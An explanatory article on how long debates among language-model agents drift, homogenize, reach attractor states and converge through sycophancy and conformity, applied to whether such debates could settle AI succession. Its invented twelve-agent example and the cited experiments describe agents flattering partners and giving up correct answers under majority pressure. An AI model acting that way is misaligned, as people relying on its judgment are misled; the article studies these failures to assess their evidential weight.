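# Drift, homogenization and attractor states in long deliberations among language models

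## Simulated deliberation and the question of AI succession

A simulated deliberation is a discussion held entirely among AI agents to reach or inform a judgment. An agent here is one running copy of a language model, with its own instructions and conversation history. In multi-agent debate, a common form, agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise over several rounds and then vote. Researchers have mostly tried it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some people hope that longer discussions of this kind could help with moral questions that humans would need centuries to talk through.

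Simulated deliberation is appealing because it is fast. Suppose twelve agents, all copies of one model but each with a different persona, debate whether humanity should hand its future to AI successors. In each round, every agent reads the others' latest messages and replies. After 1,000 rounds, all twelve say yes. At 300 words per message, the transcript comes to 3.6 million words, or about 400 hours of human speech. If the twelve replies in a round take ten seconds to generate in parallel, the whole debate takes under three hours. A thousand such debates would add up to about two centuries of talk at 40 hours a week, and a data center could finish them in days.

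However, the twelve agents may agree for reasons unrelated to the arguments. When language models talk to one another for long enough, their conversations tend to leave the question, lose variety and settle into patterns that depend more on the models than on the topic. If this happened to the twelve agents, their unanimous yes is mostly evidence about the model they are copies of.

### AI succession and the long reflection

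AI succession means AI systems replacing humanity as the main shapers or inhabitants of the future. The phrase covers several positions. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel described successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humanity went extinct. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that this description omits a larger group, who want the posthumans that take over to be transformed human beings, enhanced or uploaded to computers. A milder position is handover, in which humanity survives but AI systems make the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for handover because AI systems could be more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions and much faster. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over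 humanity*, asks what would happen to democracy and what role most people's consent would play. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that the head of Anthropic has rejected handover and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it.

The long reflection is a proposed extended period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps. The philosopher Toby Ord made it part of a strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), in which people first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a very low level and then take their time deciding what future they want. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages from earlier interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill described the idea. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating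 for 10,000 years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warned of value lock-in, where one set of values becomes permanent, for instance because a global culture converges too early or an AI system enforces the values it happens to have. A reviewer for Prospect summarizes his remedy as a society that prizes moral exploration and lets different opinions compete.

People might not be able to reverse AI succession. They can reconsider a mistaken refusal, but after a mistaken handover there may be nobody left with both the wish and the power to undo it. MacAskill argues for patience on the grounds that a delay of 10,000 years uses up only one hundred-thousandth of a future that lasts a billion years, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruining that future by more than about 1 in 100,000. This calculation holds only if waiting is safe, which is why Ord puts security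 first. It also treats a refusal as fully reversible, but Bentham's Bulldog points out that efforts to prevent a handover now make it less likely that one ever happens. Even so, a mistaken handover is so much harder to reverse than a mistaken refusal that approving one requires stronger evidence than an ordinary policy, which a later government can repeal.

Few people now expect humanity to have 10,000 years for reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favor of Ord's idea, suggests that reflection with AI assistance might make more progress in a few years than humans alone could in 1,000. In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, Stefan Torges distinguishes learning, which is coming to more accurate beliefs, from becoming, the process by which people change what they value. Torges argues that AI can speed up learning but can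 do much less for becoming, because being told where a thousand years of reflection would lead does not make anyone hold the resulting values. MacAskill similarly proposed in 2018 that AI systems should supply the arguments and humans should judge them, at least at first. Proposals to simulate the reflection itself go further, since the AI agents would also make the judgments.

### How agents converse

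A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw yields a marker that ends the reply. In a conversation, the text so far includes what the other agents wrote. Write *s* for an agent's instructions, *h*ₖ for the history after *k* messages and *r*ₖ₊₁ for the next reply. Then

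*r*ₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | *s*, *h*ₖ) and *h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + *r*ₖ₊₁.

Each reply is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the instructions and the history, and it then becomes part of the history. If the engineer among the twelve agents happens to use a striking phrase in round 3, that phrase is in all twelve agents' histories in round 4, which makes most models more likely to produce something like it.

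Unless somebody feeds in documents, search results or human comments, the conversation is a closed loop, receiving no information from outside once it has begun. The agents can still learn by working out what their premises imply, as mathematicians do, but they have no way to find out that a premise about the world is false. A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* raised this worry about human thought too, arguing that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so a long chain of steps without a check against the world is likely to contain a mistake. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being sound, independently of the rest, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37 percent chance of being sound throughout.

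All twelve agents are copies of one model, so they share the same function P. Researchers call a conversation between copies of one model self-play, and a conversation between different models mixed-play. In self-play, the agents can differ only in their instructions, the text in their context and the results of random sampling.

The persona prompt describes who the agent is meant to be, for example a farmer who distrusts large institutions. The software puts it at the start of the agent's input every time. It changes what the agent is likely to write but not the underlying model, so a farmer and a judge built on the same model still share its knowledge, blind spots and habits of phrase. The prompt's effect may not last. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an experiment in which copies of LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, moved significantly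 away from their personas within eight rounds of conversation.

A context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. A window of one million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words. The twelve agents write 3,600 words a round, so from about round 208 the oldest messages no longer fit, and the software must drop or summarize them. When the agents vote in the last round, they have read only a fifth of their debate, which doesn't include the opening statements, probably the most varied part.

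One way around this limit is a memory store, a file or database outside the window where an agent saves notes and from which the software copies relevant ones into later inputs. A memory store can keep an early objection available for 1,000 rounds. But if an agent in round 300 saves only the note "we have settled the consent problem", the agents in round 900 get the conclusion without the argument and cannot check whether there ever was one. Because the agents write the notes themselves, the store adds no outside information to the deliberation.

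### Drift, homogenization, attractor states, sycophancy and conformity

In an invented example from the twelve-agent debate, the engineer, who favors succession, writes in round 40 that AI successors would be "gardeners of the stars". The farmer, who has opposed succession until now because nobody asked humanity for its consent, replies, "That's beautifully put. You've seen further than I have, and I'm with you." The judge, previously undecided, adds, "Nine of us are now in favor, so I'll join." Over the next twenty rounds, the agents stop discussing consent and talk about what sort of garden it should be. By round 80, all twelve are writing short messages of thanks that mention a garden. When someone reruns the debate with a skeptical engineer and a different first speaker, the agents again end up exchanging thanks that mention a garden.

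Five terms describe what went wrong:

- Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its conversation partner regardless of the merits. The farmer praised a metaphor and dropped an objection that the metaphor did not address.
- Conformity is a change of answer caused by how many others hold a view and not by their reasons. The judge counted heads.
- Drift is gradual movement of topic, opinion or character that no new evidence or argument accounts for. The debate slid from whether to hand over the future to how to furnish it.
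- Homogenization is loss of variety in wording, ideas or opinions, within one run or across runs. Twelve personas ended with one image and no objections.
- An attractor state is a pattern of talk that conversations reach from many starting points and then stay in. The exchange of thanks qualifies only because the second run arrived there too.

These labels need different evidence. An experimenter can test for conformity by changing how many agents hold a view while keeping their reasons fixed. To test for sycophancy, the experimenter can change the partner's view and see whether the agent follows. Drift is harder to establish because people and models also change their minds for good reasons, so someone has to judge whether an argument accounts for the change. This distinction also matters to supporters of handover. Bentham's Bulldog lists coherence as one of the conditions to meet before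 handover, defines it as having preferences that change only in response to good reasons, and concedes that current AI systems lack it.

A single conversation is never enough to establish an attractor state. The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic reported in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping looked for something similar in debates by having pairs of agents argue for and against 20 controversial propositions for 20 turns. They used models such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, all well behind the best of late 2026. They then turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated itself, its final replies clustered in a different region from those of other models. These regions persisted when they replaced the opposing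 roles with neutral ones, and selected debates ended in similar places when they repeated them with three random seeds.

Those two checks are better evidence than the paper's separation score, which is the average squared distance from a model's final replies to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies. As Ko and Geiping define it, that distance already includes the model's own spread, so the score cannot fall below one, and two models with identical regions would score two. They nevertheless take any value above one to mean that a region is separate. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and four scored below two. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a model's debates end up in characteristic places, but less safe to conclude that every model's place differs clearly from its neighbor's.

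### Wording, ideas and verdicts

"The agents converged" can mean that they came to use the same phrases, raise the same considerations, or vote the same way. Any of these can happen without the others. A farmer who thinks succession violates people's rights and an economist who thinks it is too risky both vote no, but they share almost no ideas. Two agents can both praise "human dignity" and use the phrase to support opposite policies.

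Convergence in wording is the easiest kind to measure, and it can happen quickly. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) started conversations between two models from 50 different sentences. In 35 of them, the models began repeating each other's last message within 25 turns and usually continued to the end. Some of the other 15 conversations avoided repetition but drifted off topic. These results don't show what the models would have concluded. Varied wording doesn't show that a debate is still producing new ideas either, since it may run out of them by round 30 even if its wording stays varied for 1,000 rounds.

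A decision about succession would rest on the agents' verdict, but the verdict's value as evidence depends on how they reached it. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and said that a failure to converge would be a reason to doubt that there is. Inferring correctness from convergence works when the people think for themselves. Suppose that the question has a right answer and that each of twelve judges, working alone, finds it 60 percent of the time. A unanimous verdict is then about 130 times as likely to be right as wrong, since (0.6/0.4)¹² ≈ 130. If one judge decides and the other eleven copy, it is only 1.5 times as likely. For twelve copies of one model that have read one another's messages for 1,000 rounds, the figure is probably somewhere between these two, and nobody can tell where from the vote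 alone.

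## What mathematical models predict about repeated exchange

How strongly a unanimous vote supports the group's answer depends on how repeated exchange changes the agents' opinions. Some mathematical models of this process are simple enough to work through by hand. In the simplest, discussion changes nothing on average, and a group's final opinion is a matter of chance. In others, opinions move toward a leaning that all the agents share, or toward whatever most of them said first.

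### Debate as counting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models agents that learn from one another only by counting answers. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. An agent with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one believes the right one to degree 0.6. To reply, an agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities. These draws average out to the agent's beliefs and vary less as the total weight grows. The agent then draws its answer from those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the agent in the example gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. After each round, every agent reads all the answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer for each agent that gave it. A Bayesian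 reasoner, who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, would do the same if every answer were an independent observation.

Suppose five identical agents start with weights 3 and 2. If *c* of them answer correctly, everyone's belief in the right answer becomes (3 + *c*)/10, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. On average three of the five are right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, exactly where it started. The same holds in every later round. If *p*ₜ is an agent's belief after round *t*, then

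E[*p*ₜ | everything up to round *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁.

A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value, given its history, equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, which can go up or down but stays the same on average. The proof doesn't depend on the answer being right, so it applies equally to a "yes" on AI succession. If copies of a model start out 60 percent inclined to say yes, their expected inclination after 1,000 rounds of counting is still 60 percent.

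Voting does better than this without any debate. A majority of five independent first answers is right 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right about 98 percent of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that with enough independent voters, the right answer only has to be more likely than each of its rivals to win the vote, even if its probability is well below one half. One round of debate lowers the accuracy of a five-agent vote to 67 percent, and many rounds lower it to about 65 percent. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the agents now share whatever belief they reached by chance. They are therefore more often wrong together, and a vote can only correct mistakes that the voters don't share.

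In tests on small models, Choi and colleagues found that voting on the first answers mostly matched or beat debate. Average accuracy often stayed flat over the rounds, although Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 49 to 40 percent on formal logic.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents who all read one another meet this condition. Three agents in a line, each reading only itself and its neighbors, may not meet it. If each starts with weights 1 and 1 and only the agent at one end answers correctly, their beliefs become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief is above the average of the three, so its expected belief falls to 0.39 in the next round. Agents with different starting beliefs, such as twelve personas, can also individually fail to meet the condition, but their pooled belief remains a martingale if they all read one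 another and start with the same total weight.

### Why early accidents last

Choi and colleagues note that their model is closely related to the Pólya urn. In one example, an urn starts with three white balls and two black ones, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same color. The expected share of white balls stays at 60 percent, but in any single experiment the share fluctuates before settling at a level determined by chance. One urn may end up near 45 percent white and another near 75 percent.

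The early draws matter most because the urn holds few balls at that point. In the debate, the first round adds five answers to a total weight of five. By round 100 the total is 500, and five more answers shift anyone's belief by less than one percentage point. For the five agents above, the first round accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in where beliefs end up, and the first three rounds for about two thirds. The agents also become far more certain, since a hundred rounds multiply their total weight by about 100, even though they have received no outside information and have mostly counted their own earlier answers.

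However, the urn model does not predict unanimity, because an agent whose belief has settled at 0.7 will still give the other answer 30 percent of the time. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, observed different behavior in debates among seven copies of a small or mid-sized model, such as Llama-3.1-8B or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The number of correct agents varied widely at first, but within about two rounds it was usually either zero or seven.

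Forgetting explains part of this. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues showed each agent only the answers from the previous round. Suppose each agent's belief in an answer equals that answer's share of the previous round. The expected share still never changes, but the actual share can now drift freely until all the agents happen to agree. After that, no agent can reintroduce the other answer, so the group always ends up unanimous. Since the average stays at 0.6, the group is unanimously right in 60 percent of runs, compared with 68 percent for a vote at the start. Counting the first answers as a round, unanimity takes about six rounds on average with five agents and about fifteen with twelve. The seven agents in the experiments agreed sooner than random copying would predict, which suggests that real models adopt the majority answer more often than its share alone would predict.

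### Iterated learning

In the counting model, an agent's initial leaning enters only at the start, whereas the same trained expectations affect every reply from a language model. Iterated learning, a theory of how languages pass from one generation to the next, describes the effect of every participant applying the same leaning again.

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) considered a chain of learners. Each learner observes data produced by the previous one, forms a hypothesis about what generated the data, and produces new data for the next. All of them start with the same prior, the probabilities they give to the hypotheses before seeing any data. Each updates these probabilities using the data, giving a posterior, and picks a hypothesis at random from it. Under these assumptions, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis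 converges to that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever hypothesis the chain started from.

Take two hypotheses with prior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, each of which produces its typical datum 80 percent of the time and the other's typical datum 20 percent of the time. A learner who sees the first hypothesis's datum gives that hypothesis a posterior probability of

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90.

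After seeing the other datum, the learner still gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.37. If the chain starts with someone who holds the second hypothesis, the next learner sees that hypothesis's typical datum 80 percent of the time, and so chooses the first hypothesis with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37 ≈ 0.48. For the next three learners this probability is 0.63, 0.68 and 0.69, and it continues to approach 0.70. If the chain starts with someone who holds the first hypothesis, the probability falls toward 0.70, with values of 0.80, 0.73 and 0.71 for the first three learners.

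If a hypothesis is drawn from the prior and the data are generated from that hypothesis, a new hypothesis sampled from the posterior is also a draw from the prior, so once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Clearer data slow the chain's approach to the prior but don't prevent it. If each hypothesis produced its typical datum 99 percent of the time, the gap between the first hypothesis's probability and 0.70 would halve only about every 14 steps. Even after reaching the prior, each chain keeps switching between hypotheses and spends 70 percent of its time on the first.

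This prediction is almost the opposite of the urn model's, in which the opening moves have a permanent effect and debates that start differently can end differently. In iterated learning, the influence of the opening fades until only the shared prior remains. If twelve copies of one language model debated succession for long enough, it would hardly matter whether the farmer or the engineer spoke first, because the copies would end up saying what the model was inclined to say anyway.

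Outside information changes the chain's long-run behavior. Suppose the second hypothesis is true. In a closed loop, the long-run probability of the first hypothesis is still 0.70, and running more rounds does not correct it. If each learner also gets one fresh observation from the world that is 80 percent reliable, that probability drops to about 0.50.

Language models fit the theory only roughly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that the convergence result carries over to language models if they learn from the text in their context approximately as Bayesian reasoners would. That is a strong condition, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses such chains to measure what models expect, cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Some models do have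 priors as lopsided as the one in the example. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models without instruction tuning produced heads about 70 percent of the time when asked to flip a coin, even when the prompt described a different bias, and larger models were not noticeably better.

The result also depends on learners picking hypotheses at random. If each learner in the example instead takes the most probable hypothesis, it follows the datum it saw, and the chain spends half its time on each hypothesis. If the prior is raised to 0.85, no single datum can outweigh it, and every learner chooses the first hypothesis, even though its prior probability is only 0.85. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for telling whether a language model chooses randomly or deterministically. Without knowing this, one can't tell whether a long exchange will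 reproduce a model's leaning or exaggerate it.

### When a small bias grows

Whether a slight tilt grows or dies out depends mainly on how strongly the agents follow one another. Let *x*ₜ be the share of agents who say yes in round *t*, and suppose the expected share in the next round is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.5 + *b* + *k*(*x*ₜ − 0.5),

except that it can't go below 0 or above 1. Here *b* is the agents' own tilt toward yes and *k* is the pull of the group. Set *b* to 0.02, so that agents who ignore one another say yes 52 percent of the time.

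With a weak pull of *k* = 0.5, the share of yes answers settles at 54 percent, so the tilt has hardly grown. At *k* = 0.9 it settles at 70 percent. At *k* = 1 the share rises by two points every round until the group is unanimous, which takes 25 rounds from an even split. At *k* = 1.2 it takes ten. An observer who saw only the result might conclude that the agents had found a powerful argument.

A share that stays the same from one round to the next is a fixed point. It is stable if small disturbances shrink, and under this rule a disturbance of one percentage point becomes *k* points a round later. Fixed points between 0 and 1 are therefore stable when *k* is between −1 and 1. When *k* = 1.2, the rule has an unstable fixed point at 40 percent, and the same agents have two attractors, a unanimous yes and a unanimous no. A group that is above 40 percent in the opening round moves to a unanimous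 yes. A group that is below it moves to a unanimous no, even though its members lean toward yes.

A negative *k* describes contrarian agents, such as two debaters told to oppose whatever the other side has just said. If *k* is below −1, each overcorrection is larger than the last, and the group ends up alternating between all yes and all no. This alternation is a cycle, and it is stable if a small disturbance shrinks over one full cycle. Such a debate may look lively because the agents keep changing their minds, but the group only repeats the same two positions.

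Nobody sets *k* directly in language models. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) reports that, in models of how people learn languages, learning can push a community toward or away from using a single variant, depending on what the learners expect and how many examples they hear. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses a model borrowed from physics to predict a tipping point in debates among language models, which depends on the agents' conformity, initial bias and sampling randomness.

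### Why similar models follow the majority

A strong pull toward the majority can arise even among agents that reason correctly from a false assumption. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from the idea that a language model first infers a concept, roughly an interpretation of the question, and then writes a reply that fits it. Write θ for a concept and *z*₁ to *z*ₙ for the messages of the previous round. Then

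P(reply | question, messages) ∝ Σ_θ P(reply | θ) P(question | θ) P(θ) × P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ).

The factors before the multiplication sign describe what the agent would write by itself. The rest describes the influence of the other agents, which multiplies with every message. Suppose the question alone favors the right interpretation by 100 to 1, and each message is twice as likely under a wrong interpretation as under the right one. Seven such messages multiply the odds of the wrong interpretation by 2⁷ = 128, which makes it more likely than the right one. If the messages come from seven copies of one model that all make the same mistake, the formula counts that mistake seven times.

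Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar messages grows, the next reply comes to depend on a single concept, and the question and the dissenting messages lose their influence. They also show that when all agents are identical, the chance that a round changes their most likely concept goes to zero as more agents join, and that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding different models may not help much, since models trained on similar data tend to have similar misconceptions. The first two results describe limits with very many messages or agents, so they don't prove that twelve agents will get stuck on one concept. But in a test with eleven messages, models including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 became more likely to give a particular answer as more of the messages contained it. Showing the agents only the five most dissimilar messages weakened the effect.

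### What can make debate help

Counting answers favors neither right nor wrong ones, because both have the same influence. Anything that gives right answers more influence makes debate favor them. Choi and colleagues showed this by using the known correct answers. When they froze the answers of agents that had got a question right, debate clearly beat voting. A practical method would need to achieve a similar effect without knowing the correct answers.

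One approach is to have agents state their confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that if agents weight answers by confidence, and more confident answers are more often right, expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds. In the five-agent example, if each right answer counts 1.5 times as much as a wrong one, expected belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.65 in one round. If the wrong answers are the confident ones, it falls to about 0.55. Language models often sound sure when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use other agents' confidence.

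*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a private critique to the counting model. After reading the debate, an agent gives extra weight to the answers it finds convincing. Expected belief in the right answer rises if the critique favors that answer more than the agent's current belief does. Suppose the critique adds a total weight of 1 per round and puts 70 percent of it on the right answer when the agent's belief in that answer is 60 percent. If that ten-point advantage lasts, expected belief goes from 0.60 to about 0.64 after ten rounds, 0.67 after 100 and 0.71 after 1,000. The gain is only logarithmic because each critique is added to a growing body of earlier evidence, so in this model extending a debate from 100 rounds to 1,000 adds only about four points.

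Liu and colleagues trained the critique on mathematics problems with known answers, and Zhu and colleagues also used questions that they could mark. Questions about AI succession have no known answers, so agents debating them would have to judge arguments by what they learned on subjects where answers can be checked. The theorems don't guarantee that this judgment would transfer.

Starting with more varied answers helps in a different way, by giving the debate better material. Zhu and colleagues drew ten candidate answers and kept the five most diverse, which raised the chance that at least one was right from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The debate itself still favors neither right nor wrong answers. The paper's proof that more variety improves the outcome assumes that more distinct answers never reduce the chance of success, which is much of what needs to be shown.

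The most optimistic theorem comes from Hu and colleagues, who use the same hidden-concept model as Estornell and Liu and conclude that debate beats a vote on the first answers. They assume that the right concept predicts right answers best, that the question fits that concept best, that no agent rules it out at the start, that at least one first answer comes from it, and that messages are independent once the concept is fixed. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that this result is compatible with the martingale theorem because it covers cases where a correct answer has extra influence, while the martingale theorem covers cases where it has none.

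A single correct answer is weak protection, though. If one message favors the right concept by 2 to 1 and six favor a wrong one by 2 to 1, the messages together favor the wrong one by 32 to 1. The correct agent can prevail only if its message is far more persuasive than the others, or if the question itself strongly favors the right concept. Hu and colleagues found in their own experiments that debate beat voting on all six tasks for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on one of them by almost eight points.

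### Where real agents depart from the models

Hu and colleagues concede that independence may fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases. In a debate among copies of one model, both are likely. Liu and colleagues give a formula for what this costs a vote. If any two agents' answers have correlation ρ, then *N* agents are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twelve agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two, and a million would still be worth only two. The correlation tends to rise during a debate because the agents are reading the same messages.

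The counting model leaves out reasons. An agent that finds a real error in an argument may persuade eleven others, and they would be right to follow it, but in the model its message is one vote among twelve. The martingale theorem therefore shows that exchanging answers is useless, not that exchanging arguments is. How far language models go beyond exchanging answers is an empirical question, and the available evidence is not encouraging. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues with logic puzzles in which pressure from the majority kept agents from correcting mistakes.

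Real agents are also sensitive to the order of messages and speakers, which ought not to matter. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent may favor a message because of where it appears in the prompt. The theorem of Choi and colleagues assumes that all agents reply at once. When agents take turns, the first speaker influences everyone who speaks later in the round, so speaking order gives some agents more weight than others.

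Finally, these models take the possible answers or concepts as given. Agents in a long deliberation can come up with positions that nobody held at the start, which is one of the main reasons for letting them talk. They can also stop discussing the question, as when a debate about succession turns into an exchange of compliments. The equations cover neither case, because they only describe how opinion moves among fixed options such as "yes", "no" and "undecided".

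## Debate experiments on questions with a known answer

Questions with a known answer are unlike the question of AI succession, but they are the only ones on which researchers can check whether agents that agree are likely to be right. If agents often agree on wrong answers in arithmetic, their agreement about humanity's future deserves little trust. Agreement on correct answers would be less informative, because an agent can't recheck a value judgment the way it can recheck a sum.

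### Debate against a simple vote

Multi-agent debate became popular in 2023. Du and colleagues tested the standard procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Liang and colleagues, in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, instead had two agents argue in front of a third that acted as judge. They hoped to prevent what they called degeneration of thought, in which a model that keeps reflecting on its own answer stops producing new ideas. Du's group reported gains on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks, and Liang's group reported gains on tasks including translation.

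Comparing a debate with a single agent exaggerates the benefit of discussion, because polling several agents improves accuracy even if they never talk to each other. Choi and colleagues therefore compared debates among five agents with a vote on five initial answers. Their seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks) and judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

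| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

For both models, the vote was most accurate, and accuracy fell as the debate went on. After five rounds, a group of five Qwen agents did worse than one agent alone. About 95 percent of Qwen's loss came from two benchmarks. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 67 percent on arithmetic and from 94 to 83 percent on school mathematics, while the average over the other five benchmarks changed by less than half a point. Llama's loss was moderate and spread across six of the seven benchmarks.

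Changing the format helped little. When a central agent combined all the answers in each round, Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic was only 43 percent after two rounds. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, five rounds of debate came within one point of the vote on both benchmarks. Giving the small Qwen agents different personas, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, made debate slightly more accurate than voting on medical questions (83.8 percent against 82.4). But on school mathematics, a group that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 94 percent by voting and 74 percent after five rounds of debate.

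Choi and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent had a 30 percent chance, in every round, of adopting the previous round's majority answer instead of considering what the others had written. After five rounds, agents using this model averaged 75.8 percent accuracy, five points higher than in an ordinary debate but still below the original vote.

### Why correct agents change their answers

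Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three agents in ten combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group voted on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks before and after two rounds of debate, with five repetitions. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The changes ranged from a loss of 12.0 points, for one Llama and two Mistral agents, to a gain of 5.6 points, for one agent of each model, both on general knowledge. Many of the changes are no larger than the variation between repetitions, so the overall pattern matters more than any single figure.

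Among the agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This follows from the fall in average accuracy and doesn't explain it. Correct agents were most likely to give up their answers when no other agent agreed with them. An agent in that position can't tell whether it is the only one that is right or the only one that is wrong. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60 percent of the time. An agent that disagrees with the other two is then right only 40 percent of the time, so switching is reasonable. But if the dissenter was right, the group loses a correct answer and any reasons that might have persuaded the other two.

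Wynn and colleagues tried to counter sycophancy by telling agents that they would be rewarded only for correct answers. Switches from right to wrong answers did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often debates that began with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right failed to end with every agent right. The failure rate was 86 percent for pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents on common-sense questions, and 32 percent for groups of three Qwen3-32B agents on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge. The paper calls these failures "disagreement collapse" and attributes them to sycophancy. But the measure also counts debates in which the agents never stopped disagreeing, so stubborn agents would raise the failure rate too.

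Yao and colleagues' experiments with prompts are better evidence, because they varied agreeableness directly. The eight sets of instructions ranged from a troublemaker who reasons independently to a peacemaker who seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. Groups did worst when all the debaters were highly agreeable and best when they mixed troublemakers and peacemakers. When a separate judge made the final decision, the judge's agreeableness hardly mattered. These results show that sycophancy can harm a debate, but not how sycophantic agents are without such instructions.

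Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested conformity with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. The tested model answered last, after six participants whose answers the experimenters had fixed in advance. The conformity rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly alone but incorrectly in the group. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rate was 10 percent for Llama-3.1-405B, 24 percent for GPT-4o, 40 percent for Gemma2-27B and 95 percent for Qwen2-7B.

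The group's earlier answers also mattered. When the six had answered correctly in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o's rate rose from 24 to 38 percent. For Llama-3-70B, this rate was 34 percent after one earlier round and 44 percent after five. When the six were wrong at first and then right, Llama-3.1-8B missed 91 percent of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues count these errors as conformity too, but the model was rejecting the majority's answer, so distrust is a better name. Hiding the agents' identities might make such track records harder to use, but an agent could still count how many others gave each answer.

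### Losing the question

Debates can also deteriorate without any disagreement. In *Stay Focused* (2025), Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues ran seven-turn debates on ten tasks among three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with different expert personas. The agents voted on a solution after every turn, and the researchers define problem drift as a drop in the solution's score from one turn to a later one. Agents can therefore drift in this sense while staying on topic.

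On all ten tasks, more debates got worse between the first and last turns than got better. For questions with definite answers, the difference was usually small. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 8.7 percent got worse and 4.0 percent got better. On ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions with agreed answers, 8.2 percent got worse and 5.7 percent got better. On translation, 70 percent got worse and 13 percent got better, but the 70 percent is partly due to scoring. Becker and colleagues scored translations, summaries and paraphrases by their similarity to a reference text, so a harmless change of wording could lower the score.

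Most debates that deteriorated did not recover. The recovery rate was 45 percent on ETHICS, 19 percent on StrategyQA (whose questions require several steps of reasoning) and 9 percent in translation.

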